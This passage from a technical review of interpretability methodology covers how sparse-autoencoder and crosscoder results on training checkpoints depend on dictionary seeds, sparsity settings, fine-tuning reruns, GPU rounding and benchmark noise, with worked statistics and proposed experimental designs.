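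The model is the same in every row, so a researcher could report that almost no features persist or that most do, depending on the sparsity weight. The dictionaries with weights of 1.0 and 1.8 also had an extra loss term to revive dead latents. But a dictionary with that term and a weight of 0.4 gave nearly the same result as one without it and a weight of 0.3, so the sparsity weight is the more likely cause of the difference.

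The form of the penalty may explain part of this, though the study doesn't propose it. If q is how often a latent fires, averaged over all tokens and checkpoints, its cost is proportional to

q (1 + q/0.01).

One latent with q = 0.02 has a penalty of 0.06, while two latents with q = 0.01 have a penalty of 0.02 each, or 0.04 together. Splitting a persistent feature into an early latent and a late one therefore gives a lower penalty than using one latent throughout. The reduction is largest when latents fire often, and in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B the dictionaries with more frequent firing do have fewer persistent latents. Pythia-6.9B doesn't fit this explanation, because about 98% of its latents persist even in a dictionary where they fire more often than in any other.

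The choice of training checkpoints also affects how many latents fade early. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% do, and the share is still 25% when only their histories from step 256 onward are counted. In a new dictionary trained on checkpoints starting at step 256, only 0.02% of latents fade early. The 25% and 0.02% figures cover the same model and period, and they differ because the main dictionary was also trained on checkpoints near the model's random starting point. Ge and colleagues included 11 checkpoints from before step 1,000, so the fading latents in their crosscoders may partly depend on that choice. Retraining them on activations from step 256 onward would test this.

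A much more robust result is that a combined measure of how fast the latents change was highest between steps 512 and about 1,600 in 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries, across three model sizes and many settings. Measurements made without a dictionary show that the output matrix moved the most slightly earlier, around steps 128 to 512. So there is strong evidence that the output matrix reorganizes early in training, but we are less sure what share of its features survives.

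### One index for each seed

A crosscoder gives each feature the same index at every checkpoint, but that index is specific to one training run of the crosscoder. A crosscoder trained with a different seed could divide the same activations among different latents, each with its own consistent index and history. *Learning to Read Out* states that shared indices don't make features canonical.

The main studies of activations don't show how often this happens. Bayazit and colleagues trained every crosscoder with three seeds but reported averages of sparsity, dead latents and the increase in the model's loss (0.03, 0.16 and 0.54 for the three Pythia checkpoints). The loss increases measure how well the crosscoders reconstruct activations, but SAEs with nearly identical reconstruction can share fewer than half of their latents. The averages don't show whether a crosscoder trained with another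 seed would also have a latent for plural nouns that refer to people, or whether that latent would gain importance at the same checkpoint. Ge and colleagues checked reconstruction, interpretability and decoder norms, and none of these checks compares seeds.

*Learning to Read Out* compared latents' histories across three to five seeds for the same settings. The shares of latents that fade, persist and emerge differed by only about one percentage point. These shares are reproducible for given settings, but the latents in each group could still differ between seeds, as with the carriers in Stecher and colleagues' study.

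There are reasons to expect crosscoders trained with different seeds to disagree. The crosscoders were trained on activations from 400 million and 800 million tokens, a range in which agreement between SAEs for Pythia-70M was still rising steeply. BatchTopK may also reduce agreement, since on GPT-2, BatchTopK SAEs were much less stable across seeds than L1 SAEs. If the same is true of crosscoders, BatchTopK would be better than L1 for identifying which model has a concept but worse for finding the same latents across seeds.

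A direct test would be to train two crosscoders on the same checkpoints with different seeds, match their latents using the decoder vectors from all checkpoints joined end to end, and compare how the decoder norms in each pair change across checkpoints. Latents without a partner would show how much of the list depends on the seed. It would be more worrying if two matched latents responded to the same tokens but appeared at different checkpoints, because with only one crosscoder, either date would have looked precise and reliable.

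## Measuring a change against the variation between repeated runs

A single comparison of two checkpoints doesn't show how large a difference repeating the training would produce by itself. If a developer fine-tunes the same model twice with different seeds, they get two different models. A study that compares the original with only one of them can't separate what the training usually does from what happened in that run. Researchers can instead compare a change with the rerun band, which is the range of differences between repeated runs of the same recipe.

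The variation between repeated runs depends on what the researcher repeats. Training new SAEs on the same activations measures variation from the dictionary seed. Repeating the model's own training or fine-tuning measures variation between models. Repeating a test on the same model and SAE measures evaluation noise, which can come from randomly choosing which latents to score. Processors also round numbers differently, so the same model produces slightly different activations on different hardware.

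Repeating the SAE training and repeating the fine-tuning measure different sources of variation, so one can't replace the other. Ten SAEs trained on one fine-tuned model might all lack a certain latent, even though a second fine-tuning run would have kept it.

### Repeated fine-tuning of one model

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured variation between fine-tuning runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to call software functions. Supervised fine-tuning used 900 example answers, preference tuning used 398 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct calls. They repeated each method with several seeds and analyzed every model's activations with the same two SAEs, trained only on the base model. They therefore did not vary the SAE seed, and SAEs trained with another seed might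 have given different numbers.

The two SAEs cover layers 14 and 22 and keep 50 of 32,768 latents active. For each of 500 text passages, Chen and colleagues took the activations at the last token and multiplied the strength of each active latent in layer 14 by that of each active latent in layer 22. The connection between latents i and j has the weight

wᵢⱼ = (1/500) Σₓ zᵢ(x) z′ⱼ(x),

where x runs over the passages and each passage contributes only its 2,000 largest products. If the two latents fire together on one passage, at strengths 3 and 2, and on no other, the weight is 6/500 = 0.012. The 10,000 connections with the largest weights form the model's co-activation graph. The displacement between two graphs with connections E and E′ is one minus their edge Jaccard similarity:

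D = 1 − |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|.

It is 0 if the graphs have the same connections and 1 if they share none.

| Model and training | Displacement between reruns | Displacement from base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, supervised | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, preference, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
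| Qwen3-1.7B, preference, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, preference, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

A run is outside the band if it differs from the base model more than any two reruns differ from each other. Supervised fine-tuning is clearly outside its band, since it replaced about 300 of the 10,000 connections, while two supervised runs differed in about 180. Comparing the base model with a single run would have shown the 300 changes, but not that two repetitions differ in more than half as many connections. Preference tuning is at the edge of its band, and this light reinforcement learning is inside its own.

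The reinforcement band is harder to interpret because its runs vary in length from 100 to 300 steps and one uses a different reward. These differences widen the band, which could hide a small effect.

The base model's SAEs fitted the fine-tuned models well by the usual measure, explaining about 94% of the variance before and after both supervised and reinforcement training. But they captured the change in activations poorly. The cosine similarity between the change in the SAE's reconstruction and the actual change was only 0.32 from the base model to the supervised one, and 0.26 for reinforcement learning.

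### A false trend from different GPUs

Chen and colleagues first reported that the number of preference-tuned runs outside the band rose with training, from none of four at 12 steps to two at 29 and all four at 60. They later found that they had built the base model's graph on one type of GPU and the fine-tuned models' graphs on others. Rebuilding the unchanged base model's graph on a different type of GPU displaced it by 0.037, about as much as rerunning the training did. When they built all the graphs on one type, the counts became three, one and three, and they withdrew their claim of a trend.

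They suggest that rounding differences reorder connections whose weights are close to the cut-off. If so, rounding may also explain much of the displacement from preference tuning, which stayed near 0.033 however long the training lasted. Any small change to the model's weights would alter the rounding and reshuffle the weakest connections, even if nothing important had changed. Adding a tiny random change to the base model's weights and rebuilding its graph on the same GPU would be an easy test of this inference.

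Fixing the seed doesn't make training fully repeatable either. When Chen and colleagues ran the preference tuning twice with the same seed, data and machine, the runs were identical for five steps and then diverged.

### What a given number of reruns can establish

Supervised fine-tuning displaced the graph by 17.8 standard deviations more than the average rerun. A number this large suggests a tiny p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the training had no effect beyond rerun variation. But Chen and colleagues prove that k reruns can't give a p-value below

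1/(k + 1),

however large the displacement.

In this argument, the base model counts as one more run, so each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to be the odd one out, meaning that it is farther from each of the others than they are from one another. At most one model can be the odd one out. If two models, A and C, both were, then for any third model G, the distance from A to G would have to be both greater and smaller than the distance from C to G. The chance that the base model is the odd one out is therefore at most 1/(k + 1).

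Four reruns can give a p-value no lower than 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Four runs form six pairs, but the pairs share runs and so don't count as six independent measurements. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 supervised runs and found all 20 outside the band, which gives a p-value of at most 1/21, or about 0.048. Developers who publish their models usually release only one checkpoint for each stage of training, and even two runs of the same stage couldn't give a p-value below 1/3.

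Because every run starts from the base model, the assumption behind the limit isn't strictly true, and a real change can lie inside the band. Suppose each run replaces 100 connections, of which 50 are the same in every run and 50 are unique to that run. Each run then differs from the base model in 100 connections, and any two runs also differ from each other in 100. Half of each run's change is a consistent effect of training, yet the base model is no farther from the runs than they are from one another. So a result inside the band isn't evidence that the model stayed the same, because the comparison can miss a real change.

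Comparing two training methods takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four supervised runs were farther from the base model than all four preference-tuned runs. If the method made no difference, the two groups would separate this cleanly, in either direction, with a probability of at most

2 × 4! × 4! / 8! = 1/35 ≈ 0.029.

But the supervised runs also used different data and a learning rate ten times as high, so the test can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

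### Comparing with the base model and with random directions

Measuring only the fine-tuned model can make an old property look new. The top 1% of the active latents in layer 22 received 42.9% of the graph's total connection weight after reinforcement learning, compared with 42.7% in the base model. Shuffling the weights among the connections gave only 33%, so the concentration is far greater than chance would produce, but it was already present before reinforcement learning.

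Chen and colleagues call this comparison a matched-base control. It requires the same SAE and text for both models, and a measure that can change. With a TopK SAE, for example, the average number of active latents can't show that training made a model's activity sparser, because k fixes that number at 50 for every model.

Another control replaces the trained SAEs' encoders with random directions, keeping the same width and about the same number of active latents. With one set of random directions, supervised fine-tuning was 16.4 standard deviations from the reinforcement runs' band, compared with 15.9 with the trained SAEs. Reinforcement learning stayed inside the band with both. The detection therefore doesn't depend on anything the SAEs learned. It shows that the activations changed, but random directions can't identify which features were involved. Measuring how much the result varies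 between sets of random directions would require testing several sets.

Chen and colleagues used the trained SAEs to locate the changed connections. Supervised fine-tuning dropped 138 connections that the base model and all the reinforcement learning runs kept, and 86 of them led to one latent that fires on numbers, blank space and markup. Many came from latents for boilerplate and common function words. A plausible interpretation is that the model learned to give boilerplate less weight, but this relies on the dictionary in a way that detecting the change does not.

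### Testing whether the mechanism changed

The weight of a connection shows that two latents fire together but doesn't establish that one causes the other to fire. Chen and colleagues removed the contributions of the source latents and measured the effect on the latent for numbers and markup. Its activation rose by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the fine-tuned one. The sources were therefore suppressing its activation, and their influence was no weaker after fine-tuning, even though many of the connections had disappeared from the graph.

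They also ran a larger test, whose criteria they had fixed in advance. Let F be the source latents that appear only in the fine-tuned model's changed connections, and B the ones that appear only in the base model's. They replaced each set's contributions with those from a different passage and measured Δ, the resulting change in the model's next-token probabilities. If fine-tuning had made the new sources more important, the quantity

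[Δ(tuned, F) − Δ(tuned, B)] − [Δ(base, F) − Δ(base, B)]

would be positive. The subtraction matters because the latents in F might simply be important in both models.

On 4,816 new passages, replacing F had a large effect on the fine-tuned model. With the full graphs of 10,000 connections, the mean effect was 12 times that of a random set of latents, and the median effect was 3.5 times. But the latents in F also affected the base model, and the quantity above was negative, at −0.016 with the full graphs and −0.027 with graphs of 5,000 connections. With 2,000 connections, the latents in B had less effect on the base model than random ones did, so the test failed its validity check. Chen and colleagues therefore stopped describing the change as "rewiring".

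A test of the fine-tuned model alone would have seemed to confirm the opposite conclusion. An early trial also mistakenly combined the graph from one fine-tuned model with the weights of another. Studies with many reruns need to record which run each measurement came from, especially when the models are similar enough for a mix-up to go unnoticed.

### Noise floors for a known change

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what an SAE ought to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained harmless habits into models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military or favouring Italian dishes in conversations about food. They tested a public SAE with 16,384 latents on 12 such versions of Gemma 3 1B.

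For each version, they ran 50 general prompts and listed up to 150 latents whose activation had risen most compared with the original model. A language model then used the latents' descriptions to judge which latents related to the planted habit. To estimate how many descriptions would seem relevant by chance, the researchers applied the submarine judge to the models with the food habit, and vice versa. They fitted a distribution to seven such scores and took its 95th percentile as the noise floor.

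Only one of the 12 versions exceeded its floor, with 6.2% of latents judged relevant against a floor of 5.7%. Even if the SAE had found nothing, each version would have had a 5% chance of exceeding an accurate floor. With 12 independent versions, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. One version narrowly exceeding its floor is therefore no evidence that the SAE found the habit.

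On prompts about military subjects, however, all five submarine versions exceeded their floors. The SAE may therefore have relevant latents that fire only when the subject comes up, which would explain the failure on general prompts. A researcher who doesn't already suspect the habit wouldn't know which prompts to try.

This noise floor accounts for errors by the judge and accidental overlaps in vocabulary, but not for variation between dictionary seeds, because the study used only one SAE. Another SAE might have had a clearer latent for submarines, or none. Seven scores are also a small sample for estimating a 95th percentile. Szablewski and colleagues report that some of the floors lie above every score used to set them, while others fall below several of those scores.

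### Noise in SAE benchmarks

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured evaluation noise by itself. He ran tests from SAEBench five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the evaluation seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for estimating s from only five runs.

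| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a category from five latents (113 datasets) | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Identify a category from one latent (5 datasets) | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Predict firing from a description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Remove an unwanted association by switching off 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Remove one category but not others by switching off 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

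In the last test, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAE of recurring latents gained about 0.03 on the description test and 0.01 on identifying a category from one latent. Chanin's repeats on a GPT-2 SAE imply that the smallest reliable differences are about 0.012 on the first test and 0.024 on the second, so the first gain is probably real and the second could be noise.

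Repeating the evaluation doesn't show how much the score would change if the SAE were retrained. Chanin therefore trained four slightly different designs of Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and tested them at nine points during training. For the test that identifies a category from one latent, the seed accounted for 71% of the variation in scores, the stage of training for 24% and the design for 5%. When the test used 113 datasets instead of five, the seed's share fell to 8% and the design's rose to 27%. Three seeds are too few for precise percentages, but the contrast is large. Results from using a single latent to track a concept will probably depend heavily on the SAE's seed, particularly if the latent is tested on only a few datasets.

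Averaging over more seeds doesn't help if a benchmark measures the wrong thing. When Chanin switched off 500 latents, scores on the two removal tests fell as training went on. This would suggest that the SAEs were getting worse, but their reconstructions were improving.

### A design that separates the sources

Chanin retrained SAEs for one language model, while Chen and colleagues retrained a language model but kept the same SAEs. Comparing the two sources of variation requires training SAEs with several seeds on each of several training runs of the language model.

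Suppose researchers train a model four times and save an early and a late checkpoint from each run. They then train three SAEs with different seeds on each of the eight checkpoints, or 24 SAEs in all. The pairs of SAEs fall into four groups:

| Pair of SAEs | What can make them differ |
|---|---|
| Same run, same checkpoint | Dictionary training |
| Different runs, same checkpoint | Dictionary training and the model's seed |
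| Same run, different checkpoints | Dictionary training and the model's development |
| Different runs, different checkpoints | All three |

If 75% of latents match in the first group, 70% in the second and 55% in the third (invented figures), changing the model's seed lowers the match rate by five percentage points and training the model further lowers it by 20. The fourth group shows whether runs with different seeds develop in the same way. If the runs became more alike during training, for example, two late checkpoints would match better than two early ones. As in any comparison of separately trained dictionaries, the researchers need to measure the first group's match rate at both checkpoints and give every SAE different starting weights.

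Wang and colleagues used part of this design when they compared Pythia and Mamba. They retrained both the SAEs and the Pythia model, and found that retraining the SAEs accounted for more of the disagreement than changing the model's seed did. They didn't repeat the comparison at different checkpoints.

The design also shows where additional runs are most useful. Suppose the researchers measure a score on every SAE, such as how well its best latent identifies a concept. With R model runs and S SAEs per run, each with its own independent seed, the variance of the average score at one checkpoint is

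σ_M²/R + σ_D²/(RS),

where σ_M is the standard deviation between model runs and σ_D is the standard deviation between dictionaries for the same model. Evaluation noise adds a third term, which shrinks with repeated tests. If σ_M is 0.04 and σ_D is 0.06, then 12 SAEs on a single model run give an average with a standard error of 0.044. Three SAEs on each of four runs reduce it to 0.026 for the same number of SAEs. With only one model run, the error can't fall below 0.04, however many dictionaries the researchers train.

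Training extra dictionaries on the same model runs doesn't lower the smallest p-value a test can reach, because that depends on the number of model runs. Comparing early and late checkpoints within each run helps. If a score is equally likely to rise or fall when there is no systematic change, the chance that it moves in the same direction in all six runs is 2/2⁶, or about 0.03. This test works only for scores that can rise or fall, so it can't be used on a displacement, which is never negative.

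Most researchers can't afford to pretrain a large model several times, but they can afford to repeat a short fine-tuning run. Chen and colleagues' experiment would also need few extra SAEs. Researchers could train five pairs of SAEs on the base model and use each pair, unchanged, to build graphs for the base model and all 20 supervised runs. At less than ten minutes each, the 105 graphs would take under 18 hours on one GPU, plus the time to train the SAEs. If supervised fine-tuning fell outside the band for all five pairs, the result would not depend on one dictionary seed, though all five could still miss a concept that the base model lacks.

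The researchers should build all the graphs on one type of GPU so that hardware differences don't distort the comparison. Rebuilding a few on another type would show how much the type of GPU affects them.

### Checks that need no learned dictionary

**Distances between activations.** Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison with two measures that use the activations directly. One is the average distance between the two models' activations for the same passage. The other is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the passages that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. These are the numbers of runs outside the band:

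| Measure | Supervised (20 runs) | Preference, 29 steps (4 runs) | Reinforcement (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph connections | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Average SAE activations | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Distance between activations | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| CKA | 20 | 0 | 1 |

All four measures detect supervised fine-tuning, which is strong evidence that the change doesn't come from the SAEs. For preference tuning, the count ranges from zero to three of four, so researchers could get almost any answer by choosing the measure after seeing the results. None of these measures shows which concept changed, and an average over general text can miss a change that affects few passages. CKA also ignores a rotation of the whole activation space, even though that could stop a fixed dictionary from working.

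A linear probe trained to recognize a concept in one checkpoint can test for it in another. If the probe stops working, the concept may have disappeared or its direction may have moved, the same ambiguity as with a fixed SAE. Training a second probe on the later checkpoint helps separate these cases. If the new probe succeeds where the old one fails, the information is still there in a different form. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, and it can test only for concepts that someone has labeled. Probes also need to be retrained on different examples and compared with probes trained on an untrained model.

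**Behaviour.** Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's accuracy at calling functions from 53% to about 89%, although its graph for general text stayed within the range of the reruns. Supervised fine-tuning changed that graph much more but raised accuracy by only 11 percentage points, which could be chance in a test of 100 questions. These results don't prove that behaviour and internal structure changed independently, because the accuracy test used function calls rather than general text. Chen and colleagues also built graphs from function-calling prompts, but the reruns of those graphs varied about 25 times as much, and even supervised fine-tuning didn't stand out.

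Models that behave similarly can also differ internally. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then looked for the habit using an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations. The oracle detected the habit 41% of the time in models trained directly and 16% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. All of these models could have looked equivalent on a behavioural test. Such a test can also miss a concept that a model still represents but doesn't need for the test questions.

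In a causal intervention, researchers change a model's activations along some direction and observe what the model does. The direction doesn't have to come from an SAE; the refusal direction, for instance, comes from average activations alone. If removing it stops an early checkpoint from refusing but has no effect on a late one, the late checkpoint may have moved the concept to a different direction, stored a second copy elsewhere or stopped using it. Recomputing the direction on the late checkpoint tests the first possibility. A large effect can also be misleading, because removing any strong direction can push the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect with that of random directions that change the activations by the same amount, and to repeat the experiment on several training runs to see whether the difference between checkpoints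 recurs.
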